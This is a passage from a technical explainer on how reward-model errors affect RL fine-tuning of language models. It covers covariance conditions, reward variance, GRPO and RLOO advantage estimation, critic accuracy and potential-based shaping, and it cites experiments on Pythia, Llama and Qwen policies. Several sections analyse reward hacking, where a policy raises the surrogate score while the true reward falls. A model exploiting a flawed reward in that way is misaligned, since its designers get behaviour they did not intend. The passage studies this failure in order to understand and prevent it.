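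The table also applies to many successive small steps, because exponential updates with a fixed reward multiply together, and to RLHF with a KL penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact optimum of the penalised objective is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the surrogate reward. Here $\eta = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty, so the last three rows correspond to penalties of 1, 0.2 and 0.05. The paper calls the point where the true reward peaks the "hacking threshold". Finding it requires some measurement of the true reward, because the surrogate column doesn't show where that peak occurs.

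### Plain policy gradient favours likely answers

The exponential update is convenient to analyse, but language-model training does not use it exactly. The update matches natural policy gradient, which Razin and colleagues note would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the language model. Ordinary policy gradient weights the answers differently.

The simplest case is a tabular softmax, in which every answer has its own parameter $\theta_y$ (its logit) and $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the update for this case: each logit moves in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The true return responds to a change in the logit in the same way, at a rate of $\pi(y) A^\pi_r(y)$. Multiplying the two and adding up gives

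$$\frac{d J_r}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\, A^\pi_r(y)\, A^\pi_{r̂}(y),$$

where $t$ is training time. The covariance has $\pi(y)$ where this sum has $\pi(y)^2$, so likely answers count for more here.

With four equally likely answers, the two formulas differ only by a factor of four. When the probabilities are unequal, they can have opposite signs. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.35, the covariance is +0.0076 but the sum with squared probabilities is −0.0028. With the same reward model and policy, a small exponential step would therefore raise the true return, and a small plain gradient step would lower it. The signs differ because squaring the probabilities puts extra weight on D, the most likely answer.

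### Low reward variance slows learning

A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations. For the exponential update, the true return therefore can't rise faster than the standard deviation of $r$ times the standard deviation of $r̂$, both under the current policy. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, progress is slow even if it ranks every answer correctly.

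Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary policy gradient over a whole training run. They consider any policy that generates tokens through a softmax, and assume exact gradients and a very small learning rate. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

$$\text{constant} \times \left( \text{average variance of } r̂ \text{ under the initial policy} \right)^{-1/3},$$

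whether the reward in question is the true one or the surrogate. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The main difficulty in the proof is that a small initial gradient might grow quickly. They show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low, which prevents this.

The constant is very small because it contains a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, where $L$ is the maximum answer length. At the 512 tokens used in the experiments, this factor divides the bound by about two million, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

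A second theorem, for tabular policies, compares two reward models. One ranks every answer correctly but gives them all similar scores, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly all other pairs of answers wrongly, yet the true reward rises quickly, in time inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability. A third theorem shows that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models is better, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers may give similar scores to another's.

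These results apply only to gradient training. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance, but it also amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of their results.

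### The Pythia-2.8B experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The five differed in the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the fine-tuned policy. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written. They made a sixth reward model, with perfect accuracy but low variance, by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts used for policy training.

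They put all the rewards on a common scale and measured each model's accuracy on-policy (on pairs sampled from the initial policy) and off-policy (on UltraFeedback's pairs):

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
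| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method, for six epochs with each reward. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned surrogates raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. This lead didn't last, because with a surrogate the gold score levels off sooner and can eventually fall.

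After the first epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

The negative correlations are weak evidence, because they come from only six reward models, and the artificial one combines perfect accuracy with a slow gain. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that learning is slow when half of the prompts carry almost no signal.

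Repeats with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, gave less clear results. The correlation between variance and the gain in gold score was 0.41 in the basic repeat, 0.39 with a different gold model and 0.26 with different fine-tuning data. The correlations with the gain in surrogate reward were higher, at 0.94, 0.89 and 0.66. The formulas above would predict this difference, since the variance of $r̂$ determines how fast the surrogate reward improves, whereas true improvement also depends on how well the two rewards agree.

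### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

Accuracy is closely related to the covariance, which is also an average over pairs of answers:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r̂, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[ \left( r̂(y) - r̂(y') \right)\left( r(y) - r(y') \right) \right].$$

A pair adds to the covariance if the reward model ranks it correctly and subtracts from it otherwise. Accuracy depends only on whether each pair is ranked correctly, not on how much it adds or subtracts. In the four-answer example, the reward model ranks three of the six pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The covariance is still positive because the correctly ranked pairs have larger differences. The products of their differences add up to 0.84, against −0.44 for the other three pairs.

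The formula also shows that the pairs that matter are those the current policy would produce. Off-policy accuracy is measured on other pairs and can be misleading. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues report that such reward models work poorly for training policies and tend to cause reward hacking.

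On-policy accuracy changes as the policy moves, so a single measurement can soon be out of date. In the four-answer example, accuracy starts at 50% and falls to 15% at $\eta = 5$, where most of the policy's pairs of different answers consist of A and D.

Tests with public reward models show that neither accuracy nor variance alone is enough. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four of these models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. When used to train Pythia-1B, it produced the largest gain in surrogate reward (0.474) and the smallest in gold score (0.108). The best reward model also changed with the policy. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model that scored 74.5 on the RewardBench benchmark raised the gold score by 0.320, while one that scored 90.9 raised it by 0.278. The order was the opposite for the instruction-tuned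 version of the same Llama model.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues also ask which other errors matter, in the same single-prompt setting as their result on improbable outputs. When the answers' feature vectors are at right angles and have length one, each logit moves at the rate $\pi(y) A^\pi_{r̂}(y)$, as in the tabular case. They sort errors by their effect on the growth of the true reward:

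| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer scored above the best one | Policy can reach the bad answer | Harmful: reward hacking |
| Bad answer given a middling score | Score is above the initial average, and the answer starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful: training can stall near it |
| Wrong score below the initial average | Answer is not the best one | Usually benign |
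| Wrong score on a very improbable answer | Probability is low enough for the length of training | Benign |
| Mediocre answer given a low score | Answer starts out likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial |

Surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help the policy improve. In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad answers with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is zero, so the advantages of the best and mediocre answers are 1 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives the rates at which the logits grow, 0.05 and 0.4. The mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast, so the policy concentrates on that answer and stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, its advantage becomes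 negative and the policy moves directly to the best answer.

The covariance-style test would have rejected this wrong score, even though the policy reaches the best answer sooner with it than with the true reward. The sum with squared probabilities starts at +0.23 under the true reward and −0.0085 under the wrong score, so the true return initially falls under the wrong score. The test covers only the next step, so it can't detect a later stall. Initial reward variance is also misleading here, since it is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the faster surrogate. Shang and colleagues explain that the slowdown comes from variance collapsing during training, once nearly all the probability is on one answer.

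The time lost to the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough, but the proof requires restrictive conditions. Together they imply that the mediocre answer starts with more than 88% of the probability. The guaranteed times also grow at similar rates as the best answer's initial probability $p$ shrinks. The time grows at least in proportion to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, and at most in proportion to $p^{-1}$ with the error. At $p$ equal to one in a million, these two powers differ by a factor of only about 3. The simulations, which start with the mediocre answer at 50%, suggest that stalling is more common than the theorem alone can establish.

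If the feature vectors of the best and mediocre answers point in opposing directions, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, which makes the delay worse. If the vectors are very similar, moving towards the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, so giving the mediocre answer a low score may prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version of accuracy that does not penalize a ranking mistake when the worse answer scores below the policy's average surrogate reward, since training will usually make that answer less likely anyway. A weighted variant also gives less weight to comparisons between improbable answers.

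Four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained with 13 reward models each to test how well each measure predicted the gain in gold score. The harm-aware version usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't help consistently. The predictions were much worse when the measures were computed on prompts from RewardBench2, a public benchmark, instead of the training prompts.

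Accuracy measures can fail to predict whether a reward model will improve a policy or make it collapse. For example, the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an accuracy of 82.8% on the UltraFeedback comparisons. It produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo-2-1B (+0.281), but a collapse for Llama-3.2-1B (−1.945). A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's less than 1% of the time. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the policy. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it was nearly the same for both, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama.

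Part of the weakness is built into the measure. In the mistakes it doesn't penalize, the better answer scores lower than the worse one and both score below average, so training pushes both down. This does little damage if the better answer is mediocre, but it is harmful if that answer is the best available. The measure uses only relative comparisons, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

### When partial credit slows learning

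The same theory applies to rewards that a program computes. Shang and colleagues added two formatting instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow both. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. Since the goal was to follow both, the first reward was in error when it gave half a point to answers that followed only one, because it overrated them.

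In one test, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The first instruction was much easier, and with partial credit the policy learned only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions started out about equally easy, such as including exactly 13 numbers and putting each word on a new line, both rewards tended to work well.

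Unequal difficulty doesn't always cause a stall. With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both at a similar rate under partial credit even though one started out much easier, and the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. If the policy almost never produces a fully correct answer, the all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching later did better in that situation.

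### How far the results carry over to language models

The formulas assume separate parameters for each answer, exact gradients and a simple optimiser. Language-model training departs from all of these assumptions.

Sharing parameters matters most for the sign of the effect. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$. For a small plain gradient step in any model, the true return changes at the rate

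$$\frac{d J_r}{dt} = \nabla_\theta J_r \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{r̂} = \sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\, \pi(z)\, A^\pi_r(y)\, A^\pi_{r̂}(z)\; g_y \cdot g_z.$$

The tabular formula is the special case in which the terms linking different answers cancel. In a neural network they generally don't, so an error on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives a condition under which every sampled answer becomes less likely, including those with positive advantages. This happens when the answers with negative advantages have large gradients that point in similar directions to those of the other answers.

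The second difference is sampling. Under the update rule in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), sampling a token with probability 1% and advantage 1 raises its logit by 0.99 times the step size, while the average change over all possible samples is only 0.01 times the step size. A run that never samples a rare good answer can't learn from it, which is consistent with half of the all-or-nothing runs failing. But Shang and colleagues found the same stalling around mediocre answers when they repeated their simulations with sampled gradients, so that effect doesn't depend on exact gradients.

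The optimiser may matter as well. One indirect test uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for a small natural-gradient step, entropy falls at a rate equal to the covariance between the advantage and the log-probability. This is the same calculation as the covariance condition, with $-\log \pi$ in place of the true reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared such covariances with the entropy changes in training runs and found only weak correlations. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while the runs used a different optimiser. The covariance of the two rewards may likewise predict the effect of a real update only roughly.

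In both Princeton papers' experiments, which used sampled gradients, shared parameters and the Adam optimiser, learning was still slow with low-variance rewards and still stalled with partial credit. These qualitative predictions therefore seem fairly robust, at least for policies of up to about 3 billion parameters. Predicting which reward model will work best for a given policy is much harder, as the internlm2 results show. Both papers cover only rewards for complete answers to single prompts, and Shang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

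## Estimating the surrogate advantage from samples

The formulas so far used exact advantages. A training run has to estimate them from a limited number of sampled answers, called rollouts. The estimate $\hat{A}$ differs from the true advantage for two separate reasons:

$$\hat{A} - A^\pi_r = \underbrace{\left( A^\pi_{r̂} - A^\pi_r \right)}_{\text{advantage gap}} + \underbrace{\left( \hat{A} - A^\pi_{r̂} \right)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

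Rollouts scored with $r̂$ carry information only about $r̂$, so extra rollouts can reduce the estimation error but not the gap between the surrogate and true advantages. In the earlier example with four equally likely answers, answer D has a surrogate advantage of +0.30 and a true advantage of −0.45. If the prompt's average score is estimated from 8 other rollouts, the estimate for D is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.11. With 128 other rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.03, but the estimate is still about 0.75 above the true advantage.

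Estimation error has a random part, the variance, which averages out over many rollouts, and a systematic part, the bias, which doesn't. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats bias as the more harmful of the two, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

### A learned critic and GAE

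PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected return from each state. Write $\hat{V}(s)$ for its prediction. The residual

$$\delta_t = r̂_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

is the amount by which one step turned out better than the critic predicted. If the critic is exact, the residual's average is the surrogate advantage. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from the present step onwards, with shrinking weights:

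$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first residual remains, which has low variance but depends heavily on the critic's value for the next state. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. This difference varies with everything that happens later in the rollout.

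To see where bias comes from, let $u(s)$ be the critic's error in state $s$. Substituting it into the formula adds

$$-u(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, u(s_{t+l+1})$$

to the estimate. The first term is the same for every action in the state, so it has no effect on the expected gradient. The second depends on where the action leads, and it generally biases the gradient unless $\lambda = 1$ or the critic is exact.

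Take the earlier three-token answer, where the expected score goes from 2 to 2.5 to 1.5 and the final score is 3. Suppose the critic is right except after the second token, where it predicts 2.5 instead of 1.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimates are:

| Token | Surrogate advantage | Estimate, λ = 0 | Estimate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Third | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

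At $\lambda = 0$ the second token's estimated advantage is 0 in every rollout. At $\lambda = 1$ it is +0.5 here because this answer ended well. Answers that continue from the same point score 1.5 on average, so over many rollouts the estimate averages 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, which is correct. The third token's estimate is 1 too low, but so is the estimate for any other token the policy could have chosen there.

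*Back to Basics* tests this trade-off with a learned reward model, using PPO on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The training reward rose with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the variance is already low and reducing it doesn't justify the added bias. The training reward is the surrogate, however, so these results don't show which $\lambda$ was best for the true reward.

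### Group averages

A critic is expensive. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 GB. Many developers now do without one. They sample a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compare the scores within the group. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average score of the other answers:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{RLOO}}_i = r̂_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r̂_j.$$

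As Lambert explains, leaving out the answer's own score makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean $\bar{r}$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division and called the result Dr. GRPO:

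$$\hat{A}^{\text{GRPO}}_i = \frac{r̂_i - \bar{r}}{\hat{\sigma} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \hat{A}^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}_i = r̂_i - \bar{r} = \frac{G-1}{G}\, \hat{A}^{\text{RLOO}}_i.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Including an answer's own score in the mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 7/8 in a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate would undo this. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that the estimate without the division is proportional to the exact advantage.

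The variance has two sources. First, the RLOO baseline is an average of $G-1$ scores, so with eight answers its standard error is 38% of the standard deviation of a single score. Second, all tokens in an answer share one advantage. In the three-token example, a perfect baseline of 2 would give every token +1, including the second, which made the answer worse. These token-level errors average out over many answers, but they make each update noisier.

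GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length. Liu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Dr. GRPO drops this division too, and in their experiments wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. They found the same division in every open-source PPO implementation they examined.

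### Groups in which every score is the same

If a program marks answers right or wrong, every answer in a group may get the same mark. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantage estimates in the remaining groups are, on average, too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones.

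Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and the group size $G$ is eight. About 43% of groups contain no correct answer. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the average score is 17.6%, so the baseline is higher than the true 10%. A correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90, and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. Yang and colleagues show that more than 63% of estimates are too low for groups of two to eight, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 50%. All estimates are too low when the success rate is below $1/G$. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

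The harm depends on how the algorithm handles the uniform groups. They contribute nothing to the gradient, so skipping them leaves the summed gradient unchanged. Counting them as zeros brings both averages in the example back to 7/8 of the exact advantage. An algorithm that resamples until it gets a mixed group gives this prompt about 1.76 times its normal weight, but doesn't change the expected direction of the prompt's own gradient. Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so the problem mainly affects rewards computed by a program.

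### Dividing by the standard deviation

With a learned reward, the division causes a different problem. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50. All the true advantages are zero. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation, in the form that Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) give in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, is

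$$\hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left( 0.01^2 + 0^2 + 0.01^2 + 0^2 \right)} \approx 0.0071.$$

Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation, about 0.0071, gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. A second group with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 would get the same advantages. Without the division, the nonzero advantages would be ±0.01 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second. The division therefore increases the relative weight of the first group fiftyfold, even though its score differences are entirely reward error. The constant $\varepsilon$ helps only if it is comparable to the standard deviation; a value of 0.0071 would halve the first group's advantages.

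The same thing happens to a lesser degree when part of the difference in scores comes from the true reward. Suppose the reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt and are uncorrelated with the true reward. On a prompt whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, about 99% of the variance in the scores comes from the true reward, compared with about 1% on a prompt where the true standard deviation is 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes typical advantages equally large on the two prompts, whereas without the division they would be a tenth as large on the second prompt as on the first.

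Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within a group doesn't change their signs or the sign of their covariance with the true reward, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the total update. Low reward variance normally slows learning. The division removes that effect, whether the variance is low because the reward model distinguishes the answers poorly or because the answers are equally good.

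The effect is easiest to calculate for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The division multiplies the advantages by 2 at $p = 0.5$ and by about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or 0.99. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits an earlier study with identifying what GRPO then maximises in large groups, apart from the effect of clipping. It is no longer $p$ but

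$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad \text{whose derivative is } \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Raising a prompt's success rate from 0 to 10% increases this quantity by 0.64, whereas going from 45% to 55% increases it by 0.20.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also bias training when the reward has no error. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* analyses models that forecast random events and shows that the bias in this setting depends on the policy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the model's forecasts already cluster around 70%, and the scoring rule gives the best average score to the correct probability. Higher forecasts score better when the event happens, and lower ones score better when it doesn't. The score differences are larger for the rarer outcome, by just enough that the two effects cancel on average. The division makes the advantages equally large for both outcomes, so the more common outcome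 has the larger total effect and the forecasts drift above 70%, even with more rollouts in the group.

There is little evidence so far that these choices matter much in short training runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports tests that changed one normalisation choice at a time for a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, against 52.6% for a standard GRPO run. The two methods therefore differ by about as much as the two seeds do. The task has checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't test nearly tied reward-model scores, where the division should do the most damage.

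### One badly scored answer

As in the earlier example with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, an error on one answer also changes the advantages of the others. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that an extreme score can push the remaining advantages towards zero or give them the wrong sign. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the reward model scores the worst one at 3 but the others correctly:

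| True reward | Score | True reward minus group mean | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.76 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.3 | +1.8 | +1.72 |

The error raises the mean from 0.5 to 1.2, so the two best answers get negative advantages and the worst gets the only positive one. One benefit of the division here is that no normalised advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 in a group of four. If the bad score were 300 instead of 3, the Dr. GRPO advantage would be about 225 and the GRPO advantage would still be below 1.73, although the signs would be wrong under both methods.

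Part of this damage is estimation error. If the policy produces the overrated answer only 1% of the time, its error of 2.8 raises the prompt's average score by 0.028, so the advantage gap for every other answer is −0.028. In a group of four that contains the overrated answer, the error raises the mean by 0.7. In a group of 64, one such answer would raise the mean by only 0.04, and the other answers' advantages would mostly keep their correct signs. No group size would correct the overrated answer's own advantage, which would still be about 2.8 too high in a group of 64.

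Ono and colleagues measure how easily the sign of each answer's advantage could change. For a reward model with a linear final layer, they divide the size of the advantage by the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. The result is the size of the smallest change to the final layer's weights that could reverse the sign. In their illustrative example, two answers have advantages with the wrong sign, and the change needed to reverse it is small for both.

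### How accurate critics are

Researchers usually test critics on tasks with checkable answers, where they can estimate the correct value of a partial answer by letting the policy finish it many times. These tests measure only the critic's own error. With a learned reward, even a perfect critic would predict surrogate returns, so the whole gap between surrogate and true advantage would remain.

Kazemnejad and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of this kind in 2024. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics with PPO and used 256 continuations to estimate the value after each reasoning step. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate for at most 65% of steps. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point at close to the chance rate.

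A standard check had not revealed the flaw. The critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates that a critic is well trained. The check probably failed because much of this variance comes from some problems being harder than others. Recognising a hard problem improves the critic's predictions but doesn't help it compare two possible next steps in the same solution, and the advantage depends only on that comparison.

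VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine extra continuations from each step. This estimate is unbiased and was within 0.05 of the reference value 70–90% of the time. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took.

Larger critics don't seem to solve the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten random seeds per size. The average error was similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. They argue that a single pass through a network of fixed depth may be unable to compute some value functions, so they built a critic that reasons in text before giving a score from 0 to 10. They then tested how often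 each critic picked the best of several candidate continuations:

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Despite its general ability, GPT-5 was less accurate than the trained reasoning critic with 8 billion parameters. Its mean squared error was 0.129 when prompted with the policy's size and average success rate, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. Unlike a judge of finished answers, a critic has to predict how a particular policy will continue, including its mistakes.

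The better critic modestly improved the trained policy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for a standard critic, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues also argue that value models resist reward hacking because a baseline doesn't change the objective in expectation. This is true of the critic's errors when $\lambda = 1$, but errors in the reward model still affect the policy through the returns.

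In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's predictions follow changes in a solution's chance of success. At five stages of training Qwen3-8B-Base, they took 512 answers to 64 prompts and estimated the success rate at nine points along every answer by running 128 continuations from each point. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured success rate between neighbouring points. For standard PPO, it did so 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim cut the measured chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

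Their alternative, TPPO, has the critic output a change at each token, then sums the changes and converts the total to a probability. With the policy held fixed, this raised the critic's accuracy from 50.7% to 52.7%. Leaving out changes smaller than one standard error raised the two figures to 51.1% and 53.9%, so measurement noise doesn't explain why both critics were so close to chance. Yet training with TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%.

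It isn't clear why such a small improvement in the critic had such a large effect. Wang and colleagues also found that the signs of the advantages matched the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often after the first stage, but this is weak evidence of better tracking. They used $\lambda = 1$, so the advantage is the final result, 0 or 1, minus the critic's prediction. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one, however accurate the critic is. A standard PPO critic can predict values outside that range and get these signs wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's errors add variance but not bias, so the benchmark gain may come largely from less noisy updates.

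## Shaping terms that leave the advantage unchanged

Some reward errors are harmless however large they are, because they leave every exact advantage as it was. The main family is potential-based shaping, which adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Designers add such terms on purpose to give a learner more frequent feedback, and learned rewards can contain them without anyone intending it.

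A poorly chosen bonus can change the task. In slides, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential function, and there is no discounting, it sums to zero whenever the cyclist returns to the same place.

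In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number could make a suboptimal policy look optimal.

### Every policy keeps its advantages

Policy updates use the advantage of the current policy, which is rarely optimal, so a result about optimal policies isn't quite enough. Follow any trajectory for $T$ steps and add up the discounted shaping terms:

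$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left( \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the state values did in the proof of the performance difference lemma. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero in an endless process with $\gamma < 1$, and it is zero in an episode that ends in a state with zero potential. Shaping therefore changes the return from $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the actions were. Averaging over trajectories gives, for every policy,

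$$\tilde{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad \tilde{V}^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad \tilde{A}^\pi(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a),$$

where the tilde marks quantities under the shaped reward. Schulman and colleagues give this derivation in their paper on GAE.

If the reward error $e$ has this form, its advantage function is zero everywhere, so the surrogate and true advantages are equal. The return of $e$ is the average of $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so an update of any size changes the true and surrogate returns by the same amount.

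Even a badly misleading potential passes this test. Take the column of five cells from the first section, where only entering the bottom cell pays and a random policy has advantages of ±0.225 in the centre. Let the potential be 10 in the upper cell, 5 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, which is backwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards and values in the centre are:

| Move | Immediate reward | Discounted value of next cell | Shaped Q | Advantage |
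|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +4 | −8.847 | −4.847 | −0.225 |
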